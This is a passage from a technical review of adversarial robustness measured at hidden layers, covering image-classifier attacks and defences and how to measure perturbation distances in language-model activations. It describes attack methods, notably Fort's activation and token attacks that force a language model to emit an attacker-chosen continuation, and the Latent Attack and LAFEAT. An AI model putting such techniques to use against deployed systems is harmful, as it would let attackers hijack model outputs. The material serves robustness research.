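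Another defense based on hidden activations failed the same test. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a training method that pushes the hidden activations of different classes apart. Croce and Hein found that a network trained this way had an accuracy under attack of 0.28%, not the reported 32.32%. Separating the classes in a hidden layer evidently does not ensure that the network withstands small input changes.

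Latent adversarial training of this kind no longer comes close to the best result on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks the fine-tuned network 76th of 99, with the newest entries dating from 2024. The top network reached 73.71% with a larger design and 300 million additional synthetic images. A network with the same design as the fine-tuned one reached 58.04%, with no extra data listed.

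### A study that found hidden layers more robust

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023) conclude that hidden activations are always more robust than inputs at the same level of "information distortion". They studied attacks on the activations sent between devices in split computing. Most of their networks contained a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses the activations before transmission.

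They ran ten attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. On a ResNet-152 with a bottleneck, every attack succeeded less often on the activations than on the input. They report that the success rate was 57% lower on average and 88% lower for one attack.

Their theoretical claim depends on how they define distortion. They use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Let X be the input, Y its true class and T the activations. Distortion is I(X; Y) − I(T; Y), the information about the class that is present in the input but missing from the activations. An input attack produces an altered input X′ and altered activations T′. A hidden-layer attack leaves X unchanged and produces altered activations T*. Setting the two distortions equal gives

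I(X′; Y) − I(T′; Y) = I(X; Y) − I(T*; Y).

Under their assumptions, an altered input cannot contain more information about the class than the original, so I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). It follows that I(T*; Y) ≥ I(T′; Y), so the activations keep at least as much information about the class after a hidden-layer attack as after an input attack.

A numerical example shows where the advantage comes from. The original input contains 3 bits of information about the class. An input attack reduces this to 2 bits in the altered input and 1 bit in the activations. The formula gives a distortion of 1 bit, the difference between those two amounts, and leaves out the bit that the attack removed from the input. A hidden-layer attack doesn't change the input, which still has 3 bits, so the same distortion leaves 2 bits in the activations. The two attacks are not equally strong in any ordinary sense, because the input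 attack removes 2 bits in total and the hidden-layer attack removes only 1.

Mutual information also differs from accuracy. If an attack makes a classifier label every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, its output still reveals the true class completely, but its accuracy is zero.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues limited either the maximum change to any one number or the mean squared change, and used the same limit at the input and the hidden layer, rather than this definition of distortion. This comparison depends on the scale of the activations. In the second toy network, the L∞ distance is 0.18 at the input and 1 at the hidden layer, so the hidden layer appears 5.5 times as robust. Dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 lowers the hidden-layer distance to 0.1. The hidden layer then appears less robust than the input, although every prediction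 is the same.

A limit on the mean squared change also allows a longer perturbation when there are more values to change. With a limit of 0.01, an attacker can make a change of L2 length up to 10 in a layer of 10,000 activations, and up to about 39 in an image of 150,528 values.

Some of the gap may arise because some attacks suit images better than activations. The largest difference came from Triangle Attack, which searches only a small set of frequency patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks confined to small search spaces have trouble finding harmful changes in compressed activations. In networks that reduced the size of the data without a bottleneck, the same attack did almost equally well on images and activations, with a difference of 0.25%.

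The bottleneck looks less robust in a side experiment. Using images from five ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on the compressed activations of the same ResNet-152 design, with a limit of 0.01 per activation, and accuracy fell from 77.95% to 0.45%. An attacker who knows the network and uses its gradients can evidently defeat it at the hidden layer, even if less informed attacks often fail.

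The contradiction with Kumari and colleagues therefore comes at least partly from how perturbations are measured. Their limit lets the hidden-layer attack copy most successful input attacks, which makes it hard for the hidden layer to appear more robust than the input. An equal limit per element can make either one appear more robust, depending on the activation scale.

Training probably contributes too. Kumari and colleagues used networks adversarially trained on their inputs, which raises robustness at the input in particular. Zhang and colleagues used standard classifiers and versions trained to compress their activations, which would be easier to attack at the input. Applying both limits to both kinds of network would separate the two explanations.

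### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Random noise often fades as it passes through a network. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*, added Gaussian noise at individual layers of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as long as that layer's activation vector. The resulting change shrank rapidly over the following layers, relative to the length of each layer's activation vector.

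A linear layer with 100 inputs can show why this happens. Suppose it stretches one direction by a factor of 5 and shrinks the other 99 by half. An activation vector of length 10 in the stretched direction grows to length 50. Random noise of length 1 is spread over all 100 directions, so the layer typically shrinks it to about 0.7. The noise falls from 10% of the activation vector's length to about 1.4%.

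A worst-case perturbation can lie entirely in the stretched direction, in which case it grows from 1 to 5 and remains 10% as long as the activation vector. The layer therefore removes most of the random noise but none of the worst-case perturbation. A very small hidden-layer perturbation can thus change the classification even if random noise fades as it passes through the network.

Zhang and colleagues found that random noise at the bottleneck with a standard deviation of 1 per activation reduced accuracy to 20.78%, while a PGD perturbation limited to 0.01 per activation reduced it to 0.45%. A standard outlier detector flagged all the noisy activations but almost none of those altered by PGD.

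Random noise and adversarial attacks also differ in their effect at the input. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet-18 whose convolutional layers represented their inputs with a small number of learned patterns. Without adversarial training, the network classified 23.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under heavy random noise, but only 0.01% under a PGD attack.

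Hou and colleagues then modified those layers to reduce the influence of large, isolated errors, and compared each layer's activations for ordinary and attacked images. The attacks changed the modified network's activations less, and in the example they show, the difference was clearest in the deeper layers. With adversarial training, the modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.9%, compared with 43.7% without the modification. Their layer comparison shows how strongly the front part responds to an attack, which the two toy networks' identical hidden-layer distances do not show.

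### Comparisons of layers from 2026

None of the studies from 2026 that compare layers in image models measures the smallest perturbation at each depth. They differ in where the perturbation is applied and in whether it is chosen to cause errors.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added random noise to the activations of one layer and then tested the network on altered inputs. Their main network had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones and classified small images of clothing. They shaped the noise to vary most in the directions in which a chosen type of input change moved the activations. They then used unaltered images to retrain the layers after the noisy one.

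Noise always worked best at one of the convolutional layers, but which one depended on the input change. With a worst-case input attack of size 0.10, shaped noise gave 54% accuracy at the second layer and 49% at the first, while noise that ignored correlations between units gave 37% at the second and 56% at the first. For motion blur, the third layer worked best. Preble and colleagues did not test noise at the last fully connected layer, which produces the logits, because adding noise there is equivalent to adding it to the output.

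These results do not show that early layers are more robust. The experiments added random noise to the hidden layers and made worst-case changes at the input. They also retrained five layers when the noise was at the first layer, but only two when it was at the fourth. This additional retraining may partly explain the advantage of the early layers.

Accuracy figures for noisy networks also depend on how the attack handles randomness. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when attacking networks with random components. They measured 26.3% accuracy for one such defence, whose developers had reported 52.8%.

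In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied natural corruptions, such as blur and changes in contrast, to input images and compared the resulting activations with those for the original images. They did not use worst-case changes or perturb a hidden layer. In the early layers of a ResNet-18, the two sets of activations were most similar near the start of training and became less similar as it continued. In the deeper layers, similarity did not decline steadily.

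Yang and colleagues tested whether this loss mattered by training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and intervening in their early layers. Standard training gave 39.2% accuracy on corrupted images. Freezing the early layers partway through training raised this to 42.5%, and restoring their weights from an earlier point raised it to 43.1%.

The front part's response to corruption can change during training, so the same corruption may move the activations farther later on. The network may therefore become less robust to corrupted images even if the hidden-layer distance grows. Measuring both the distance and this movement at several points in training would reveal this.

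*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* perturbs hidden activations and uses gradients to choose the direction. In its tests on balanced datasets, it raises the error only for classes with below-average accuracy. For the other classes, it looks for a perturbation that lowers the error, which is the opposite of a worst-case change. Its test results are error rates on new images, which don't measure how far the activations at any layer are from a decision boundary.

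## Making the measurement in language models

An image classifier has one activation vector per layer, but a language model has one per token at each layer. If a prompt has T tokens and the residual stream has D numbers per token, the back part takes T × D activations. In EleutherAI's open model Pythia-1.4B, D is 2,048, so a 100-token prompt gives 204,800 activations at each layer. The experimenter has to decide which tokens' vectors the perturbation may change and what counts as a class when the output is text.

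The input distance has no direct counterpart for text, because a token can't change by 0.01 the way a pixel can. It can only be replaced by another token. The first continuous values in the model are the embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer. A proven lower bound on the distance measured there can still show that some replacements won't change the prediction. For example, if the bound for one token's embedding is 2, then replacing that token with one whose embedding is less than 2 away can't change the prediction.

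### Defining the class

The simplest choice of class is the next token. Pythia models choose among about 50,000 tokens and the Qwen2 models among 151,936, so every prediction has many alternatives. A change from "big" to "large" counts as a flip, even though the meaning hardly changes.

For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can compare only the logits of the answer letters. If the model's top token is one of those letters, the smallest perturbation that changes the chosen letter is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the top token. For example, if the top token is A, any perturbation that raises B's logit above A's also changes the top token, but a smaller perturbation may raise an unrelated token's logit above A's. A third option is a classifier head, a small layer trained to sort the model's activations into a few classes.

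A class can also be a whole passage. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, treats every possible continuation of t tokens as a separate class. The model must use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. If it samples tokens at random, the same activations can produce different passages, so a changed passage would not prove that the perturbation changed the class.

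The exact formula for the last hidden layer needs one adjustment, because language models normalise the final residual stream before they compute the logits. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by one positive number, which cannot change the order of the logits, so the boundary is still flat. The formula gives the exact distance if the experimenter leaves out this division and multiplies the learned factors into the output weights.

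Keeping the division makes the Taylor estimate inaccurate. If the toy network normalised its activations (3, 1) this way, its logit gap would be 0.89 instead of 2, and the estimate would be 1.58, while the true distance would still be 1.41. In some models, the normalisation step also adds a learned constant to each entry after dividing. This generally curves the boundary, so the formula is no longer exact.

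### The scale of the residual stream

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the length of the vectors varies with depth. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports a typical distance of about 50 between two activation vectors at the input to the second layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) gives an average of 81.59 at the input to the seventh layer. A perturbation of length 40 is therefore about 80% of the typical distance at the second layer's input and 49% at the seventh's.

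Part of that difference may come from the data, since the first figure is for the last token of 10-token texts and the second is for all tokens of 128-token texts. Either figure can serve as a unit, as can √ν, the square root of the total variance. The root-mean-square distance between two randomly chosen activation vectors is √2 times √ν.

Heimersheim and Mendel also measured some perturbations as angles, turning the activation vector without changing its length. Angles do not depend on the layer's scale. A turn of 40 degrees moves the end of the vector by 68% of its length. But the smallest angle that flips a prediction gives only an upper bound on the hidden-layer distance, because a shorter perturbation that changes the vector's length may also flip the prediction.

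### Choosing which tokens to perturb

Allowing more tokens to change can shorten the distance. Suppose the logit gap is 4, the back part is linear, and the gap's gradient has length 0.5 at each of 16 tokens. Changing the classification through one token's vector requires a perturbation of length 8. If all 16 vectors may change, the combined gradient has length 2, so the distance falls to 2 and each vector moves by only 0.5. A long prompt can therefore appear more fragile than a short one just because it has more vectors to change.

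The effect of choosing which token's vector to perturb also depends on the layer. The model computes the next token's logits from the last token's vector, and only attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the final attention step, changing an earlier token's vector cannot affect the next-token prediction, so the distance for that token is infinite.

Activation patching experiments show where this transfer takes place. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a variant that swaps activations between a model and its fine-tuned version as both process textbook summaries. From layer 14 onward, swapping the activations of the text had no effect, and the tokens after the text carried the difference. In lower layers, the instruction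 before the text also contributed.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the best layer for restoring a model's ability to detect errors depended on the token. At one position, restoring the activations worked best at layer 15, and the effect fell sharply after layer 30. At the last token of the prompt, it worked best at layer 35. At another position, restoring the activations also brought the ability back, but replacing them with their average did no measurable harm. A model can therefore respond to a change at a token it does not need, so deleting tokens to see which ones matter may miss a place where a small perturbation would change the classification.

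The last token is not always the right choice either, even at an early layer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports patching tests on rhyming verse with Qwen3 models of six sizes. Copying the activations of the last word in a line could change the rhyme in the next line, and the peak effect rose from 0.48 in the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.74 in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Copying the activations of the line break, which comes after the last word, had no measurable effect at any size.

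If an attacker can insert activations directly, the relevant tokens are the ones the attacker controls. Fort's examples are systems that add retrieved documents to a prompt as vectors and models that insert images among the text tokens in the same way. When there is no particular attacker to consider, it is useful to report the distance both for the last token alone and for all tokens together. The distance for all tokens is a lower limit for every other choice of tokens at that layer.

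The experimenter can also use a text edit to set the unit of distance, by measuring how far the edit moves the activations, as with input attacks on images. The activations can be compared token by token only if the edit leaves the number of tokens unchanged. For that reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching tests to replaced and misspelled words, and excludes examples whose two versions have different token counts.

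### How much text a few activations can control

Fort measured how much text an attacker can control by changing activations. He took a prompt of random tokens and chose a random continuation of t tokens. He searched for a change to the embeddings of the first a tokens that made the model output exactly that continuation. He normally used 300 gradient steps, and he did not limit the size of the change.

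For each value of a, Fort estimated t_max, the continuation length at which half the attempts succeeded. It rose in proportion to the number of tokens controlled:

t_max = κa.

The constant κ is the number of following tokens an attacker can fix by controlling one token's vector. In most of the experiments the attacker controlled the whole prompt. The results for eight models were:

| Model | Activations per token (D) | Following tokens fixed per token controlled (κ) | Activations needed per fixed token (D/κ) |
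|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |

Fort also tested more restricted attacks, in which the attacker could change only a random fraction f of each vector, or one perturbation had to work on n prompts at once, each with its own continuation. On Pythia-1.4B, the results followed t_max = κfa/n. An attacker who controls a quarter of one token's vector should therefore be able to determine about 32 tokens.

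Placing up to 100 other tokens between the altered tokens and the continuation did not weaken the attack on Pythia-70M. With 2,000 tokens in between, controlling one token's vector still determined about eight tokens of the continuation.

Fort explains these results by a mismatch in dimensions. An image classifier has thousands of input values and few classes, so regions belonging to many classes can lie close to any image. In a language model, the experimenter can vary both the number of controlled activations and the number of classes. Each extra token in the continuation multiplies the number of classes by about 50,000, and eventually there are too many to reach by changing the controlled activations. If every fixed token uses up the same number of activations, κ should be proportional to D.

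The table supports this only roughly. Pythia-2.8B has more activations per token than Pythia-1.4B, but controlling one of its vectors determines fewer tokens. Phi-1 has the same width as Pythia-1.4B but only a third of its κ. Training evidently matters as well as width. The search may also have done worse on some models, which would lower their κ even if suitable perturbations existed.

Fort also expresses the result in bits. Each activation is a 16-bit number, and picking one of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, so the number of bits controlled for each bit of output is

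χ = 16D / (κ log₂ V).

The simplest version of the theory predicts that χ is 1, but the measured values run from 15 to 49. Since log₂ V is about 15.6 for all these models, χ is almost the same number as D/κ and adds no independent evidence. Many of the 16 bits may also go unused, as Fort acknowledges.

The bit count allows a comparison with attacks on the text itself. On Pythia-70M, Fort replaced the first tokens of a 40-token prompt one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. He needed to control about 8 tokens for each output token he forced, whereas controlling one activation vector forced 24. In bits, the two attacks are much closer, at 8.3 bits of control per bit of output for tokens and 21.7 for activations. This comparison covers only one small model. Replacing tokens one by one can also miss better combinations, so the token attack may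 be stronger than it appears.

None of these figures is a hidden-layer distance, because Fort did not try to keep the perturbations small. He lists attacks with a size limit as future work. In an example from the published version, Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, changing 25 of the 1,024 activations for the first token made a model continue "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The largest single change printed is 8.19, and together the printed changes have an L2 length of 17.7, which is only an upper bound on the distance to "turtle" at the embeddings.

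Fort ran his detailed experiments only at the embeddings. He says attacks at later layers worked equally well, but gives no figures for them.

### Flat regions around real activations

Small random changes to a language model's activations often have surprisingly little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by perturbing the last token's vector at the input to GPT-2 small's second layer. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

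One experiment compared real activations, produced by text from the web, with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. When the starting point was a real activation, rotating it in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas the output began to change immediately when the starting point was a random vector.

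Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. They suspect that the model corrects small errors. On this view, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another and later layers have to suppress the interference. One reader replied that any model that works well should have plateaus, because small variations in a text rarely change the correct continuation. Heimersheim found this reasonable but pointed out that it does not explain how the network produces them.

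Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at the edges of these regions. They recorded the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, A and B, and moved in 50 steps along the straight line between them:

h(α) = A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1.

At each step, they put h(α) into the run on prompt A and measured how far the final activations moved. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activations stayed nearly constant at first, changed abruptly partway along the line, and then stayed nearly constant again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two sentences about a dusty book, the activations changed at a fairly steady rate.

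They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models showed an almost steady change. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

This experiment comes closer to measuring a flip than the one on GPT-2, because Janiak and colleagues also tracked the gap between the logits of the two prompts' top tokens in the pairs with dissimilar meanings. The gap followed a similar pattern, with a sharp change between two flat stretches. The point where the prediction changes gives an upper bound on the hidden-layer distance. If A and B are 50 apart and the prediction changes halfway between them, the distance is at most 25. This is only an upper bound because the line from A runs toward one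 particular activation, B, and the nearest boundary may lie in a quite different direction.

For the unrelated prompts, even this bound may be unavailable. The altered vector goes into a run that still contains the earlier tokens of prompt A. At the end of the line, the run combines A's context with B's last vector, so its prediction may differ from the one for B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the flat regions in GPT-2 Large to the model's layers. The regions were flatter and their borders sharper when more layers separated the perturbation from the measurement. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant left the flat regions in place, but doing the same to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed them. The MLP blocks responded weakly to changes inside a region and strongly at its border.

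### Judging the distance from inside a flat region

Inside a flat region, the Taylor estimate can rank models in the wrong order as well as overstate their distances. For example, suppose models P and Q each have a logit gap of 4. In P, the gap falls by 0.01 per unit of distance for the first 20 units and by 1 per unit after that. In Q, it falls by 0.05 per unit for the first 40 units and by 1 per unit after that.

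| | Taylor estimate | Distance to the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 400 | 23.8 |
| Model Q | 80 | 42 |

P has the larger estimate because it is less sensitive near the starting point, but its flat region is smaller.

KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs can also be a poor indicator of whether the prediction has flipped. Heimersheim and Mendel sometimes defined the edge of a flat region as the point where this divergence passes 0.5. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, and a perturbation changes these to 55% and 45%. The KL divergence is 0.54, but the top token is the same. If the probabilities start at 51% and 49% and swap, the prediction flips with a KL divergence of only 0.0008. Measuring the distance to a flip therefore requires tracking the logit gap.

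A search can avoid the weak gradient by starting outside the flat region. The experimenter takes the activations of another prompt that leads to a different prediction, moves in a straight line toward the original activations, and finds the point on that line nearest the original where the prediction changes. An algorithm such as FAB, which repeatedly steps back toward the original point, can then look for a closer point on the boundary. The gradient is large near the boundary, so it gives a clearer direction than the gradient at the original activations. Using several starting prompts is better, because different lines may cross different parts of the boundary.

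### Sensitive directions

Some directions lead out of a flat region within a shorter distance than others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving a real activation toward another real activation changed the output within a shorter distance than moving it toward a random vector with the same statistics. They took this as a sign that the model responds most to directions that represent concepts.

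Heimersheim later lost some confidence in this result. The direction from a base activation to a target is the target minus the base, so moving along it also removes part of the base activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal accounted for much of the effect. They perturbed every token at the input to GPT-2 small's seventh layer, in texts totaling about 2 million tokens, and replaced the old directions with differences between two other activations. These differences had nearly the same effect as differences between random vectors with matching covariance.

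Both had a much larger effect than directions drawn without using the covariance. Language models respond weakly to most uniformly random directions, so even a poor search may look good when compared with them. Random directions with the covariance of real activations are a harder test for a search.

Lee and Heimersheim measure average sensitivity by reporting the mean KL divergence at each perturbation length. A mean of 0.1 could mean that every token's prediction changes slightly, or that one in ten changes a great deal. They do not search for the worst direction, so their results do not give the smallest perturbation that flips a particular prediction.

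Researchers have also perturbed activations along directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Lee and Heimersheim found that some of these directions had more effect than their covariance-matched baseline and others less, depending on the type of autoencoder. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from such directions and found no flat regions around them like those around real activations. A search that starts from an artificial activation may therefore find a flip at a smaller perturbation than one that starts from a real activation.

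Contrastive directions have given clearer results. To make one, the experimenter averages the activations for each of two matched sets of prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin, and subtracts one average from the other. In experiments from 2026 on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, perturbations along these directions changed later activations at much smaller sizes than random perturbations did. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones.

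Contrastive directions are good starting points for a search, but they do not necessarily give the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. Moving along one tests how a model responds to a change in one concept, and a shorter move in a direction with no obvious meaning may reach the decision boundary.

### Which layers matter

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested the effect of depth more drastically by deleting layers or swapping adjacent ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the top token. Changes to the early and final layers did the most damage, and deleting middle layers did little.

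Deleting a layer is the same as adding a perturbation that cancels its output at every token. If the prediction stays the same, the test has ruled out only that perturbation, and a much smaller one in another direction may still change the prediction. The fact that models tolerate the deletion of middle layers therefore does not show that hidden-layer distances are large there.

A study of damaged text separates two other meanings of a layer's importance. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave five language models mainly school mathematics problems with typos, scanning errors and four other kinds of damage. They first measured how far the damage moved each layer's activations:

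divergence = 1 − cosine similarity between the average activation vectors for the clean and damaged text.

They then looked for the layers where the damage could be undone. For problems that a model solved only in the clean version, they copied the clean activations into one layer of the run on the damaged text and counted how often the model then solved them.

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large in the early layers and then shrank, by a fifth to three fifths for most kinds of damage. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it usually started small and grew with depth. Copying clean activations helped most in the early layers, with the best results at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. In these two models, copying tended to help least in the layers that moved most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88.

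That pattern is not firmly established across all five models or all layers. Labiosa and colleagues checked whether copying clean activations into every layer at once repaired at least 80% of the failures, and only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B both failed. Mistral-7B still showed the pattern, but Gemma-2-9B had a positive correlation of 0.39. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

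Early restoration may also have a built-in advantage, because clean activations at layer 1 give every later layer a clean starting point. If activations are restored only at layer 30, the earlier layers still process the damaged text, and each new token the model writes can draw on their activations through attention. Divergence grows with depth in Llama-3-8B, so this advantage alone could produce part of the negative correlation there.

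The comparison between models is more direct evidence that divergence is a poor guide to wrong answers, because the model whose activations moved more kept more of its correct answers. In a further test with three other kinds of typing error, the divergence at the final layer was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. But Llama-3-8B still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved when the text had no typing errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60% to 72%.

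Small differences between activations can also have a large effect on the output. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports swapping activations between two contexts for the same ambiguous word. The final-layer activations for the two contexts looked similar, yet swapping them changed the models' predictions accordingly. A large component shared by both vectors can keep their cosine similarity high while a small remaining difference determines the output, so activations that diverge little at a layer may still lie close to a decision boundary.

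## Checking whether any input could produce the perturbation

A network can have a tiny hidden-layer distance even though no input can change its classification. Suppose the input is a single positive number x, and the front part copies it to two units, so h₁ = h₂ = x. The back part gives a logit gap of 1 + 5(h₁ − h₂), which is 1 for every input because the two activations are always equal. But lowering h₁ by 0.1 and raising h₂ by 0.1 brings the gap to zero, and the length of that change is 0.14. If the 5 were 5,000, the hidden-layer distance would be 0.00014, and every input would still get the same class.

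Here the front part's stretching factor is √2, so the input distance must be at least 0.14/√2 = 0.1. This guarantee is correct but very weak, because the true input distance is infinite.

An activation vector is reachable if some permitted input produces it. In the example, the reachable vectors lie on the line where both activations are equal. The perturbation (−0.1, +0.1) is perpendicular to that line, so the perturbed activations are unreachable. Anyone who uses a hidden-layer distance as a proxy for robustness to altered inputs therefore needs to check whether the perturbed activations are reachable.

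### How much of a layer inputs can reach

Early layers often have many more activations than the input has values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the first layer of Jiang and colleagues' convolutional network has 49,152 activations. Small changes to the image can move those activations in at most 3,072 independent directions. On average, no more than a quarter of the length of a random perturbation to the activations lies in those directions.

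*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) expresses this limit with the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each input value. A small input change r moves the activations by approximately Jr, so small input changes can produce only perturbations of approximately this form. A late layer with 512 units has fewer activations than the image has values, so comparing the two counts doesn't rule out any perturbation there. Depending on the Jacobian, small input changes may still be unable to move the activations in some directions.

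The answer also depends on which inputs are permitted. An attacker who uploads image files can choose any pixel values, but a camera records only real scenes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class occupy about 10 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class, many of which look like noise to a person, occupy about 3,060. A noise-like image may therefore produce an activation vector that no photograph can.

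### Searching for a matching input

The practical test is to search for an input whose activations match the perturbed ones:

1. Find a small perturbation δ that flips the classification, and set the target to h + δ.
2. Starting from the original input x, adjust a new input x′ to make its activations F(x′) as close as possible to the target. After each step, move x′ back into the permitted range if it has left it.
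3. Record the remaining mismatch, ‖F(x′) − (h + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖.
4. Run the whole network on x′ and record whether the class flips.

The mismatch starts at 1, because the search begins with x′ = x, where the activations are h. It falls to 0 if an input produces the target activations exactly. In the opening example, no input brings it below 1, because h is already the closest reachable point to the target.

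The mismatch and the class should be reported separately because an input can change the classification without matching the target. In the second toy network from the previous sections, which multiplies its first input by 10, the smallest hidden-layer perturbation moves the activations from (3, 1) to (2, 2). The smallest input change that reaches the boundary moves them to about (1.02, 1.02). The classes tie at both points, even though the mismatch is 0.98. Conversely, if the target is just beyond the boundary, even a small mismatch may leave x′ on the original side.

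If the class changes at x′, then x′ is a real failure however large the mismatch, and its distance from x is an upper bound on the smallest input change that alters the class. If the class does not change but the mismatch is close to 0, repeating the search with a slightly longer δ may show whether an input can change the class.

### The Latent Attack

Kumari and colleagues built an input attack around this kind of search in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. Their Latent Attack works as follows:

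1. Run the image through the front part, and use PGD to find a change to the activations that increases the network's error, within the limit for that layer.
2. Adjust the image in small steps, within the limit on pixel changes, to bring its activations closer to the altered ones.
3. Return to step 1 with the new image, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

(The published pseudocode uses the symbol for the back part in both steps, where the method needs the front part.)

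The repetition helps because there may be no image that produces the first target. Each new round starts from the activations of an actual image, and the attack chooses a new target from there. Someone testing one particular δ should keep the target fixed, since later rounds pursue different perturbations. The paper defines the target as the smallest perturbation that flips the class, but the algorithm uses PGD with a fixed limit, so its targets may lie well beyond the decision boundary.

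The table compares percent accuracy under the Latent Attack and under PGD applied directly to the image. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Layer used | Latent Attack | PGD on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 90.78 | 92.52 (100 steps) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 47.46 | 47.41 (10 steps) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 22.87 | 23.01 (10 steps) |

The Latent Attack was clearly stronger only on MNIST, and its results in the table are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each dataset. Kumari and colleagues had found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks were much easier to attack than the input. Turning those hidden-layer perturbations back into images removed nearly all of the advantage over attacking the input directly.

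The attack also worked best at the first or second layer, although deeper layers were generally more vulnerable to direct perturbations. Perturbations at deeper layers may be harder to reproduce with an image, or the search for a matching image may become harder with depth. The paper does not report how much mismatch remained after the search, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Attacks guided by hidden features

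Yu, Gao and Xu later found a more effective way to use hidden layers when attacking the input. In *LAFEAT* (2021), they trained a small extra classifier on the activations after each block of layers, without changing the network itself. Their attack adjusts the image to mislead both the network and one of these classifiers. Once it has misled the extra classifier, it concentrates on the network's own output.

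LAFEAT does not try to reproduce a chosen activation vector, so it does not test whether a particular perturbation is reachable. It does show that information from hidden layers can help to find harmful inputs. These are some of its results on CIFAR-10 networks trained with different defences, again as the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Defence | PGD (100 steps) | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
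|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.09 |
| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 35.94 |
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.94 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.26 | 60.04 | 59.94 |

On the two most robust networks in the table, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack. Its results in the table also come from a version that uses far more computation than AutoAttack, although a version that uses less achieved almost the same results.

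Besides using hidden features, the method uses a new loss function, a schedule of shrinking steps, and separate attempts to reach each wrong class. Yu and colleagues tested every combination of these four techniques on 14 defences. Adding the hidden features lowered accuracy more, on average, than adding any of the other techniques, whichever ones were already in use.

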